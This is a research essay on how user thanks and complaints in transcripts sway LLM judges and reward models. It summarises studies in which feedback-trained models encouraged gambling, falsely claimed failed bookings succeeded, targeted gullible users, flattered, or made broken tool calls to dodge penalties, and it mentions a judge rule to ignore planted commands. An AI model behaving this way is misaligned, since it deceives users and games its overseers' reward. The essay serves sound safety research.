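The third step matters most in the middle of a conversation. If the assistant's next message begins "Glad that helped", swapping in a complaint just before it makes the assistant look oblivious, and the judge may lower the score for that reason. The easiest replies to swap are the user's last one and any that the assistant didn't acknowledge.

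*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) provides a good model for the procedure. The researchers had 18 language models judge human call-centre agents from 3,000 real transcripts, on questions such as whether the agent acknowledged the customer's concern. They then changed one irrelevant detail, such as the agent's name or level of politeness, and had the models score the transcript again. When they edited the conversation itself, another model checked that the meaning had stayed the same. Depending on the judge, 5.4% to 13.0% of yes-or-no verdicts changed. Explicit instructions to be fair helped only modestly.

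One change in the study added a note about the customer, such as "angry customer", to the top of the transcript. This is close to a reaction swap, since the judge only reads the transcript and rates the agent, but the customer's own words stayed the same. The study's two main measures, the share of verdicts that change and the average size of score changes, also ignore direction. If ten verdicts improve and ten get worse, the share is the same as if all twenty improve, but an assistant would gain by pleasing users only in the second case. A reaction-swap test therefore has to record whether each score rises or falls.

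### Complaints with facts and complaints with feeling

"It fails on line 12" and "This is useless" are both complaints, but the judge can check only the first against the program. A test that swapped one for the other couldn't separate the effect of the factual claim on the score from the effect of the user's mood.

Even a complaint without details can be informative. In their tests with planted errors, Don-Yehiya and colleagues also varied how much the simulated user said about the error. A small model fixed 49.2% of the errors with no complaint, 59.5% when the user said only that something was wrong, 65.9% when the user identified the problem, and 80.8% when the user explained how to fix it. All of these complaints were justified, but real users also complain about good answers.

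Some complaints are accurate but concern only the user's own wishes. A language model classified just 47.9% of complaints and corrections in real conversations as ones that would apply to everyone who asked the same question. One user asked for a pasta recipe and only afterwards said it should be vegan. The assistant should now change the recipe, but a judge has no reason to lower the first recipe's score.

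The test can separate facts from feeling by varying them independently. Suppose a judge scores 100 programming conversations from 0 to 10. In half of them the assistant's program works, and in the other half it crashes on line 12. The user's neutral reply asks for an extra column in the output, and the other versions add a sentence or two to it. With invented figures, the average scores might be:

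| Added to the neutral reply | Program works | Program crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| "Thanks, this is great." | 8.5 | 7.7 |
| "This is useless." | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| "It fails on line 12." | 6.8 | 4.0 |
| "It fails on line 12. This is useless." | 6.3 | 3.3 |

The user's report about line 12 lowers the score of the crashing programs by 3.0 points. The report is useful there, because the judge had mostly missed the fault. But it also lowers the score of the working programs by 1.2 points, even though it is false for them and the judge could have seen this by reading the line. So to some extent, the judge accepts the user's report without checking it.

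Adding "This is useless" to the report lowers the score by another 0.5 points if the program works and 0.7 if it crashes. The insult adds no facts about the program, so the average drop of 0.6 is probably due to tone.

On its own, "This is useless" lowers the score by 0.9 points on average. This drop is harder to interpret because annoyed users may be more likely to have a broken program, and a judge who can't run the code could reasonably take that into account. Repeating the test with a judge who can see the results of running each program could test this explanation. If annoyance still lowers the score by 0.9, the judge is responding to the tone.

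### From reaction weight to incentive

Thanks from the user raise the score by 0.5 points when the program works and 0.7 when it crashes, so the reaction weight w averages 0.6. That is 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale used in the earlier flattery example. At this weight, outright flattery wouldn't increase the total reward, even if its effect lasted for five reactions. Slight extra warmth would, because its threshold was only 0.05. Even a weight this small could be enough to change an assistant's manner.

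Measuring such a small weight takes many conversations. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 100 conversations give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 0.9 points, or 0.03 to 0.09 on the smaller scale, which includes the threshold of 0.05. About 860 conversations would narrow the interval to between 0.05 and 0.07.

The test should also vary how many replies are thankful. If five thankful replies raise the score no more than one does, the judge is counting thanks once per conversation, and the assistant gets much less reward for a lasting good mood than it would if every thankful reply counted.

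Even a high reaction weight creates little incentive if the assistant can't change how users react. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) measured a related kind of influence by training a classifier to identify the assistant from simulated users' messages alone. The user model and its aims stayed the same while the assistant changed. With only one user message, written before the assistant responded, the classifier did no better than chance. With two or more, it chose correctly between two assistants 51.3% to 55.4% of the time, depending on the pair. The assistants therefore had only a slight effect on what these users wrote. Real people may respond more strongly, and a simulator whose users hardly respond to the assistant would make a judge with a high reaction weight look safer than it is.

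## Whether training on reactions teaches a model to shape users

In *Dataset Signatures*, assistants had only a slight effect on what simulated users wrote, but they had not been rewarded for having one. Training could strengthen such an effect if it raises the score. The closest experiment so far is in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025), which trained chat models on the ratings of simulated users and then examined how the models treated those users. The models are small and date from 2024, so the results show what this kind of training can produce, not how today's assistants behave.

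### Training on simulated ratings

The main experiments start from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talks with a batch of simulated users. After every assistant message, a second language model reads the conversation and estimates how the user would rate that message from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations by average rating count as thumbs-ups, and the bottom sixteenth count as thumbs-downs. KTO, an algorithm that learns from separate good and bad examples, then makes every assistant message in the first group more likely and every assistant message in the second group less likely.

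Williams and colleagues built four settings:

| Setting | Assistant messages | What the simulated user rates highly | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
| Political questions | 1 | Agreement with the user's ideology | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |
| Booking | 2 | A booking without errors | To hide that the booking had failed |
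| Advice on an action | 2 | Whatever leaves the user feeling good | To leave out the risks of the action |

The original model almost always behaved well, with some exceptions in the advice setting. But harmful behaviour appeared in all four settings within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters changed in the same way.

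In the two one-message settings, the rating comes directly after the assistant's message, with no user reply in between, so these results concern only ratings. A fixed judge with its own standards would see no thanks from the user in such a conversation and could mark down advice to keep gambling.

The other two settings are more relevant to transcript-based rewards, because the user replies before the assistant's last message. A frozen language model, prompted to adopt the user's point of view, reads the conversation and returns a number as the rating. A satisfaction estimator used as a fixed judge would work the same way, so the rating resembles that judge's score more than a real user's click.

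### Advice that changes the next rating

In the advice setting, the user is considering something risky for the first time. One user has had a stressful time at work and asks whether online bingo would be a safe way to relax. After the assistant answers, GPT-4o-mini estimates on a five-point scale how likely the user now is to try it. The simulation converts this estimate into a probability and uses it in a random draw that determines whether the user goes ahead.

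The simulated user then learns what they decided and how it felt, and tells the assistant both. The assistant responds, and GPT-4o-mini rates the response as an emotional user would. Users who took the risk have a good experience, which tends to raise their later ratings.

Training taught the model to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. In the notation used earlier, the path is

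m₁ → s → action → u₂ → m₂ → rating

The first message earns part of its reward through something the user does outside the chat and then reports in a reply. A fixed judge would read the same reply. If it gave any weight to a happy report, encouraging the user could also increase the reward it assigns, although a judge that took the dangers of gambling into account might deduct more for the missing warning than it added for the user's good mood.

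The experiment doesn't show how much of the change came through this path. The reward averages the ratings of both messages, and some users may have liked encouragement as soon as they read it. Rating only the second message would separate the two effects.

Williams and colleagues call it unrealistic that harmful actions lead to better ratings. Many people who try online bingo do lose money the same evening, but the harm often comes long after a pleasant first experience. A conversation that ends that evening would then contain only the pleasant experience.

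### The failed booking

In the booking setting, a user might want three tickets to *Hamilton* for a wedding anniversary. The assistant asks for the date and theatre, then calls a search tool, which always returns an error. The user can't see the error, and the assistant's instructions state this. The rating prompt adds that the user doesn't like errors.

An assistant that admits a booking failed gets a poor rating for a fault it didn't cause. The trained model avoided this by claiming that the booking had succeeded or by asking for more details as if nothing had gone wrong. It also cast doubt on the plan, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

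The user doesn't know the facts, so they believe the false claim and their thanks are sincere. A judge that sees only the messages would have no reason to doubt those thanks. The user learns the truth at the theatre, after the judge has rewarded the conversation.

Casting doubt works by changing what the user wants. Someone who no longer wants to go to New York won't complain about missing a flight, and their next request will probably be easier to satisfy. Of the behaviours in the four settings, this comes closest to the path through the next request. A judge that ignored the user's thanks could still give a high score to the pleasant conversation that follows about other destinations.

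Williams and colleagues also used a fixed judge to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, while keeping the user's rating as the reward. This helped in some settings. In the booking setting, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

### Finding the users who respond

Not everyone in therapy wants encouragement to keep gambling, so Williams and colleagues divided the users in that setting into two groups. Susceptible users rated encouragement highly, while the others preferred the chatbot to advise against gambling. The chatbot could read notes from earlier sessions, which described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on it.

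Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them and gave the rest appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the susceptible group became smaller.

The model could learn to target users even without the word "gullible" in the notes. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both groups, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to encourage people who liked red. It learned this faster than the original model had learned to target gullible users, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made the original model more careful.

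Two more variations show that users' replies help the model identify who is susceptible. In one, there were no notes and the user's first message gave only faint hints. The model struggled to tell the groups apart in conversations with one assistant message but had no trouble in those with two. In the other, both groups began with identical messages, so the model could only identify susceptible users from what they wrote later. After training, 75% of its conversations with susceptible users were harmful, compared with 20% for other users.

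A user's reply therefore shows the judge how the user reacted and also shows the assistant what kind of person it is talking to. Hiding reactions from the judge would not hide this information from the assistant, which has to read the reply to answer it. If flattery is still rewarded in some other way, the assistant can still choose which users to flatter.

Ordinary tests are poor at detecting such selective behaviour. On public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the trained models often scored about the same as the original. The model trained with 2% susceptible users showed no difference.

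### Why ten turns were no worse than two

The flattery arithmetic suggests that longer conversations should make the problem worse, because a good mood can affect many later reactions. But Williams and colleagues trained on up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two.

They attribute this to unstable training and a method too weak for long conversations. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods improve. This is plausible, because the algorithm gives every message in a conversation the same label. In a ten-message conversation, a flattering opening gets the same label as the nine other messages, which may not have affected the rating, so the algorithm needs many more conversations to detect the flattery's effect.

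But the same result would appear if manipulation earned little extra reward in long conversations, for instance because users grow suspicious. These exploratory runs can't show which explanation is right. Training on whole conversations has become much more common since 2024, so researchers could now repeat the test with stronger methods.

### Thanks and regret in real conversations

Real users also thank assistants that have misled them. In a January 2026 study, Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, in addition to the rated conversations described earlier. They used language models to look for the risk that a user would form false beliefs, let the assistant make their moral judgments, or hand it decisions that depend on their own values.

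Severe cases were rare, and the most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The assistant seldom invented claims outright. More often, the user looked for confirmation of a belief, the assistant gave it, and the user then made a larger claim based on it. In most conversations with a moderate or severe risk of false beliefs, the risk grew as the conversation continued.

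The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. Users had visibly adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because people don't always return to the chat to describe what happened.

One summary covers about 50 cases in which users came to believe conspiracy theories or other distorted accounts of reality. Typical replies include "you've opened my eyes" and "this makes so much sense". Some of these users ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and most still held the belief when the conversation ended. Another summary covers about 50 cases in which users sent romantic partners or relatives messages that the assistant had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". A language model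 wrote both summaries and used illustrative phrases instead of exact quotations to protect privacy.

A user might write "You've opened my eyes" after adopting a distorted belief, but a student might also write it after a good explanation. A capable judge could probably distinguish the two cases if the belief concerned a plot by intelligence agencies. This would be harder if the belief concerned another person's thoughts or feelings, which were the most common subject of distortion. If the assistant declares that a partner is a narcissist and the user says everything finally makes sense, the judge has only the user's account of the partner to go on.

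The regretful replies are valuable because they show the judge that a seemingly helpful draft did harm, which may not be clear from the draft alone.

As the first section described, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received an above-average share of thumbs-ups. Sharma and colleagues found this pattern in every subject area, so it isn't just a result of people rating relationship advice more generously than code. But each rating applied to a whole conversation, so nobody can tell which message prompted it. The study also doesn't show how users would have rated more careful answers. The researchers didn't train a model on the ratings, so they identified a possible incentive but didn't test whether a model would follow it.

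The researchers came a step closer to training when they tested a reward model, but it barely changed how common troubling answers were. For comparison, they built one artificial scorer that always avoided such answers and another that always chose them. The reward model fell between the two and sometimes picked a troubling answer when a better one was available. The program that classified the answers was inconsistent, so the true effect may differ from the measured one. The test also can't show whether a model would shape users over several turns, because no user replied to the answers.

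### How flattery changes trust and ratings

Controlled experiments can supply the comparison that Sharma and colleagues lacked, because they randomly assign people to different chatbots. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three such experiments with 2,405 people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a past conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o, one instructed to treat their behaviour as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified.

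People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25%. They were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a written scenario and read a single answer. Flattery raised their sense of being right by 62% and 43%.

Participants also liked the flattering version better. In a preprint covering two of the experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people in the live experiment rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They trusted its competence 8% more and its morality 9% more.

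These results show that an assistant's messages can change both a user's state of mind and the rating they give in the same conversation. They don't show how flattery compares with an ordinary, balanced answer, because the comparison chatbot was told to condemn what the participant had done.

In the preprint, some participants called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair" or praised its "honest assessment", and such comments were about as common for the critical version. This matters for judges because a user's praise for an assistant's honesty was no evidence that it had been honest. The tenant who wrote "you're the first one to be straight with me" could have meant it sincerely after either a flattering or a critical answer.

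*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline was an ordinary chatbot with no special instructions. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, and the other two were told to flatter the user, either mildly or strongly. Each of 200 participants used one version to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. Separately, the researchers tested how often each version gave the right answer after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong one.

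| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Respect rating, compared with objective | Satisfaction rating, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mild flattery | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strong flattery | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The ratings are on five-point scales. Participants clearly preferred every other version to the objective one, and they also trusted the baseline more than the objective version. But neither flattering version did significantly better than the baseline, which was already quite agreeable. On one benchmark, the baseline sided with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, while a neutral model would do so 50% of the time.

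If a developer trained the baseline on ratings like these, the reward would discourage it from becoming franker but give it little reason to flatter people more. Williams and colleagues found a stronger effect, with models that became steadily more extreme, probably in part because their simulated users were instructed to prefer extreme answers. But an average over 50 people per version could also hide a few who love flattery, and a trained model would learn to find those users. The margins of error for the differences in the table are about 0.25 to 0.3 points either way, so flattery could also raise ratings slightly among users in general.

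It is also unclear what the participants disliked about the objective version. Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed both how much the chatbot agreed and how warmly it wrote, so people may have objected to its manner rather than its disagreement. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a friendlier style didn't change how right people felt they were, but it did affect how they saw the chatbot.

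Both studies rely mainly on questionnaires, which are closer to ratings than to replies. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised training with real and simulated users, measured sycophancy in the messages themselves. In conversations with real people, sycophancy tended to escalate on both sides. A more sycophantic message from the model predicted a more sycophantic reply, which then predicted more sycophancy from the model. The same happened with messages that sought a personal relationship, where the user's influence on the model (a coefficient of 0.139) was stronger than the model's influence on the user (0.074).

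This is evidence that the assistant's messages influence users' replies in real conversations, although no one rewarded the model for it. The simulated users were highly sycophantic from their first reply, while real users changed only gradually. When a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model became less so in its next message. Results from simulated users, including those of Williams and colleagues, may therefore be least reliable in long conversations, where these differences have time to build up.

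### Training with reactions visible and hidden

Nobody appears to have published the experiment that would answer the question directly. Researchers would train two copies of the same model with the same fixed judge and the same simulated users. The judge would read full transcripts for one copy and, for the other, transcripts with the user's reactions removed but all the facts and requests kept. Any consistent difference between the copies would come from letting reactions affect the score.

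The simulated users would need a state of mind that the assistant can change and the experimenters can record. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) describes simulators that come close to this. They are trained on logs of real conversations, and at every turn they produce hidden thoughts and a hidden rating as well as a visible reply. Assistants trained on the hidden ratings did as well as assistants trained on an outside judge's scores, with less than half the computation. That comparison varied the source of the score. The missing experiment would keep the judge, vary what it reads, and use the hidden thoughts and ratings only to measure what happened to the user.

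The conversations should include questions with known answers, so that the experimenters can measure the quality of the answers separately from how happy the users are. Some conversations should offer the model an easy way out, like the failed booking, and a small share of the users should be susceptible to flattery. The experimenters would report those users' results separately, because an average over all users could hide them.

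If the copy trained with visible reactions leaves users more trusting and grateful without answering more questions correctly, that would be good evidence that the reactions taught it to shape users. If it also answers more questions correctly, the reactions carried useful information too. The outcome could easily differ by task. For example, complaints might improve its code while thanks make its personal advice worse.

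Both copies might learn to talk users out of difficult requests. This would suggest that they learned to do so because their replies influence the user's next request, which affects their reward even when the judge can't see reactions.

If the copies behave alike, the judge may give reactions too little weight to matter, or the training may be too weak to exploit them, as Williams and colleagues suspected of their ten-step runs. Measuring the reaction weight beforehand with a reaction-swap test would help distinguish these explanations, as would training a third copy with a judge instructed to reward thanks heavily. If that copy doesn't learn to please its users either, the training method is too weak for the experiment to be evidence against the incentive.

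The experimenters would have to repeat each training run several times, since chance can make two runs differ. A final trial could assign each participant to one of the copies without telling them which, and test their beliefs about a checkable question before and after the conversation. This would show whether habits learned from simulated users also influence real people's beliefs.

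## Hiding or filtering user reactions before judging

Developers who suspect that user reactions distort a judge's scores can remove some or all of them from the transcript before the judge reads it. A reply affects the score through the evidence it gives about the answer, its tone, and the request that shapes the rest of the conversation. Removing text reduces the first two effects more than the third, and may also remove information the judge needs.

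### Hiding every user message

The most drastic method is to show the judge only the assistant's messages. Mastra's *Multi-turn judge scorer* describes such a judge, part of a software toolkit for building AI agents. The developer writes a criterion in plain English, for example that the assistant gave weather forecasts for London, Paris and Tokyo and suitable packing advice. A language model reads the assistant's messages as a numbered list and returns 1 if they meet the criterion and 0 if they don't. The list leaves out the user's messages and the results of any software tools.

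Even with the user's messages hidden, the assistant's messages can reveal the user's thanks and complaints to the judge. If an assistant message begins "Glad that solved it!", the judge will probably infer that the user was pleased. A policy could learn to write this after a failure too, because the judge has no user message to compare it with. Mastra guards against commands planted in the transcript by marking it as untrusted and instructing the judge to ignore them. This wouldn't stop a false report of the user's satisfaction, because the report isn't a command.

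The route through the next request also stays open, because the judge still rewards the stern letter that a vindicated tenant asks for.

The judge also loses a lot of context and, as Mastra points out, can't assess a reply such as "Yes, bring one." without the question. The criterion in Mastra's example makes up for this because the developer scripted all five user messages and knows what the agent had to answer. Developers can't write such a criterion in advance for real users, who may ask anything. For criteria that depend on the user's messages, Mastra recommends scoring turns individually or building a custom judge that reads both sides of the conversation.

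A short statement of what the user wants could replace the user's messages. In *Context Does Matter* (2024), crowdworkers rated the relevance and usefulness of a system's responses after seeing different amounts of the dialogue. They agreed more about relevance when they saw the whole dialogue, but they agreed strongly about usefulness after seeing only part of it. An automatically generated statement of the user's need raised agreement on both.

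For the tenant, the statement might be "The user wants to know whether a landlord may keep a deposit because of a worn carpet." This leaves out the tenant's relief and gratitude. But if the summarising program also reads the later messages, it might write "The user wants help against a dishonest landlord". The judge would then be given a grievance that the assistant encouraged, presented as a neutral description.

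### Judging each message without what follows

In prefix-only judging, the judge scores each assistant message using only the conversation up to and including that message. The judge sees the user's question, so an answer like "Yes, bring one." makes sense, but it doesn't see how the user replied.

*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo et al., 2026) uses prompts of this kind. Its judge reads the task, the recent conversation and one assistant message, and predicts the 1-to-5 rating the user would give. The conversations are recorded and the model under test writes only one message, so it can't affect any of the user's replies.

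In many-turn training, the policy writes the earlier messages too. The judge's input excludes u₂, the user's reply to m₁, when it scores m₁, but includes it when it scores m₂ and every later message. If training credits m₁ with those later scores, the policy can still earn reward for m₁ by pleasing the user.

Prefix-only judging can even increase this reward. In the earlier example, flattery costs 0.2 in quality once and raises the chance of thanks by 0.4 at each of five reactions. With a judge of the full transcript, it pays when w exceeds 0.1. Now suppose that the judge scores five messages separately and training adds up the scores. If each score depends only on the latest reaction in the prefix, four reactions count, because the judge never sees the fifth. The threshold rises slightly:

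0.2 / (4 × 0.4) = 0.125

But if each score depends on all the reactions in the prefix, the first reaction counts four times, the second three times, the third twice and the fourth once. That makes ten, and the threshold falls to half of what it was with the full transcript:

0.2 / (10 × 0.4) = 0.05

Crediting each message only with its own score avoids this. Neither the user's thanks nor an easier next request then adds to a message's reward, so all three routes are closed. But it also means returning to one-turn rewards, which Wu and colleagues blame for passive assistants. The judge would have to recognise a good clarifying question before seeing the user's answer.

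A judge that can't see reactions may also miss what users disliked. Wang, Guo and colleagues compared their judge's predictions with the ratings of the actual users, who were planning meals, gifts, trips or how to learn a skill. They used F1 to measure how well the judge detected dissatisfaction; a score of 1 means it found every dissatisfied turn without a false alarm. On a subset of 20 users, a judge based on Qwen3-8B scored 0.046, which means it missed nearly all the dissatisfied turns. Giving the judge notes on how the same user had rated messages in other tasks raised the score to 0.351. Even with stronger models, no version exceeded 0.43.

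How much this matters depends on what the developer wants to reward. A user can be dissatisfied with a correct answer, and that shouldn't affect a score for correctness. But users in this study could also give reasons, such as missing detail or a plan that was unusable in practice, and those are relevant to a score for quality. The notes have the same drawback as personas, because they expose the judge to past reactions that the policy may have influenced.

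### Keeping the facts and dropping the feeling

Instead of hiding a whole reply, a developer can have a language model rewrite it to keep only the facts and requests. "This is useless, it fails on line 12" becomes "It fails on line 12." The tenant's "I knew it. Thank you, you're the first one to be straight with me" would disappear. The user's tone can then no longer affect the reward, but the reply's factual claims can still serve as evidence, as the developer intends. The user's next request also remains in full.

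Some replies are hard to divide into praise and factual report. "It works now, thanks" praises the assistant, but it also reports a result that someone could check by running the program. The rewriting model should keep "It works now", even though a user who trusts the assistant too much may say so without testing anything.

Hiding praise probably loses less information than hiding complaints. *Open-Domain Dialog Evaluation using Follow-Ups Likelihood* (2022) used a language model to estimate how likely various user replies were in a conversation and compared the estimates with human ratings. The average correlation was 0.39 for negative replies and 0.24 for positive ones. The replies came from a prepared list, though, and real complaints may be less reliable.

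A reaction-swap test can check the rewriting. If the thankful, neutral and complaining versions of a reply are identical after rewriting, the reaction weight for that reply is zero. Any "Glad that helped" in the assistant's next message would still need the same rewriting.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint is more useful than its polarity, meaning only whether the reaction was positive or negative. To use polarity, they trained small models with KTO towards messages that had drawn praise and away from those that had drawn complaints. To use content, they gave GPT-4o-mini the criticised answer and the complaint, had it write a better answer, and trained the small models to imitate that. As a control, GPT-4o-mini answered the same requests without seeing the complaint. The results with conversations from WildChat were:

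| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna-7B | MT-Bench, Mistral-7B | WildBench, Vicuna-7B | WildBench, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Polarity of reactions | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Showing the complaint helped on MT-Bench, which consists of 80 short questions with one follow-up each. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, both models did worse with the complaint shown than with it hidden, and Vicuna fell below its score before training. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess unspoken wishes may make a model follow explicit instructions less closely.

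The comparison with polarity is not quite fair, because only the other two methods used a stronger model to write the answers. The experiment also trained models on rewritten answers, without a judge scoring transcripts. The result is still a reason for caution, because a complaint can accurately reflect what one user wants and yet make a model worse at serving others.

Any method that hides or filters user reactions has to find them first. Using a prompt that Liu and colleagues had improved, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the user messages that contained feedback in full conversations. Of the messages it picked out, 61% contained feedback. Newer models may do better.

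Failures that users respond to politely are a particular problem. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained a small shopping agent each night on the day's attempts that a separate, frozen model had accepted. This model read the user's request and reaction but never the agent's work. One version rated only how satisfied the user seemed. It scored a simulated user's "thank you so much for trying to help me!" as a complete success, although the agent had bought nothing. In three of five training runs, the agent trained on one to three such failures on the first night, then collapsed and almost entirely stopped buying things.

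The next version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. In a test on 2,622 recorded reactions, the share of polite farewells and complaints that it misclassified as success fell from 15.8% to 1.0%. But it also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% compared with 70% before. Its labelling guide contained an example almost identical to the farewell that had caused the problem, so the improvement may be smaller with other users.

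With this version, four of five agents scored 53 to 60 out of 100 after two weeks, close to the 63 of agents that learned from the true outcomes. The fifth collapsed after one polite farewell. By day 60 the four had dropped to between 9 and 22, although few of their lessons were failures. They had learned from only about two attempts a day, a tenth as many as the others, but Kongsilp could not establish whether this caused the drop.

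Reading the user's reaction carefully didn't help when the user was mistaken. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers could not see the database that showed whether the agent had done its job. One asked the agent to cancel all their flights and thanked it warmly, although it had not completed the task. The filter interpreted such thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. After training with this filter, the larger of two agents completed 4% of test tasks, down from 23%. Training on true outcomes also lowered its success, to 13%, so the misplaced thanks explain only part of the decline.

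### Checking a reaction against the message

A filter that checks the assistant's message as well as the user's reaction can catch some undeserved reactions. Users often complain when an assistant rightly refuses a harmful request, so Peng and colleagues needed such a filter for WildReward, their reward model trained on follow-up messages from WildChat.

They first had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages. It labeled 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. In a sample the team inspected by hand, about 86% of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous answer.

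For the full dataset, the language model sorted reactions into five levels: rejection, correction, neutral, positive engagement and clear satisfaction. The published prompt lets it settle unclear cases by looking at the quality of the answer, so some labels may reflect the model's opinion instead of the user's. Peng and colleagues then refined the labels in three steps:

1. They relabelled a neutral message as positive if the user had given positive feedback on a similar message within two turns. This added 12,310 positive examples, an increase of 29%.
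2. They had the language model check complaints for justified refusals. If the assistant had refused and the request was harmful, the complaint did not count against the answer. This corrected about 572 labels.
3. They discarded the remaining neutral messages, which left 186,000 labelled examples.

They trained reward models to predict the level of satisfaction from the conversation and the answer. To see what the first two steps contributed, they retrained the smaller model without them and tested whether it preferred the right response in each pair:

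| Version | Refusing harmful prompts | Answering harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All steps | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without the refusal check | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| Without the added positive labels | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Without either | 39.7% | 95.5% |

The 572 corrected labels make up about 0.3% of the dataset. Without the correction, the reward model scored the harmful answer higher more than 70% of the time, much as Meta's heart model gave valid refusals low scores. The correction reduced this error but increased the share of harmless prompts for which the model scored a needless refusal higher, from 3% to 28%. Average accuracy on the two tests rose from about 63% to 81%, but a developer whose users rarely ask for anything harmful might not like the trade-off.

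A language model can perform this check because the transcript shows both the request and the refusal. Checking whether a complaint about tenancy law is justified would be much harder. The check covers only negative reactions, so it doesn't remove users' praise for going along with improper requests.

The added positive labels extend a user's approval to neighbouring messages that the user didn't comment on, which could cause trouble in live training. Peng and colleagues found this reasonable in 18 of the 20 cases they examined, but those conversations were with older models, so no policy could exploit it. If the policy in training had written the messages, one flattering remark could raise the scores of several answers around it.

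Filtered reactions still carry useful information. On a benchmark that tests whether a reward model prefers correct answers despite misleading style and length, the larger WildReward model was right 69.7% of the time, while the best of eight conventional reward models reached 62.8%. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because users complain about long-winded, wrong answers. Training Llama-3.1-8B with WildReward's scores raised its average on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6. None of these benchmarks measures flattery directly.

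### The pull of complaints

In the WildChat sample, 17% of user reactions were complaints and 1% were thanks. If a reward gives +1 for a positive reaction, −1 for a negative one and 0 for a neutral one, the average reward is 0.01 − 0.17 = −0.16. Halving the complaints would raise that average by 0.085. To get the same gain from thanks, the assistant would have to raise their share from 1% to 9.5%. With data like these, the incentive to avoid complaints may well be stronger than the incentive to earn praise. If the developer removes praise from the transcript and keeps complaints, avoiding complaints is the only incentive that reactions still provide.

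Most users may be satisfied even with so many complaints and so few thanks. When Wang, Guo and colleagues asked users to rate every assistant message, they were satisfied with 6,799 of 8,060, or 84%. These were paid participants with planning tasks, so they aren't directly comparable to WildChat's users, but the contrast suggests that satisfied people mostly move on without saying so.

An assistant can also escape complaints and other penalties without giving better answers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes one way that Cursor's coding model did so. The training system originally discarded examples in which the model had called a software tool incorrectly. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. The team fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. After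 noticing that the model was making fewer edits, the team also changed the reward to stop the needless clarifying questions mentioned earlier.

The same could happen with a filter on reactions. WildReward's data leave out neutral replies, which does no harm with old conversations. In live training, however, an assistant could avoid a bad label by steering the user to a new subject before they complain. After a doubtful answer about the deposit, it might add, "Shall I draft the letter now?" If the tenant says yes, the filter discards the reply and the doubtful answer gets no penalty. Using a prefix-only judge to score the messages that receive neutral replies would fix this, at least for faults the judge can detect.

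### Errors that only the user can see

The main objection to hiding user reactions is that these reactions can reveal errors the judge misses, as the planted-error tests showed. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested real complaints. According to their approximate automatic check, a small model fixed 26% of the problems without the complaint and 53% with it, and a larger model fixed 70% without it and 89% with it. In the planted-error tests, complaints also led to more changes in content and fewer in style, while the judge that compared the revisions tended to favour changes in style.

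This is a problem for filters too, because a judge may be worst at checking the complaints that would help it most. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash compare two revisions by a smaller model, only one of which fixed a planted error. Gemini chose the right revision 87.7% of the time when it could repair the error without help, and 72.2% when it needed the complaint to do so. A judge that counts only the complaints it can confirm might therefore reject sound ones about the errors it overlooks.

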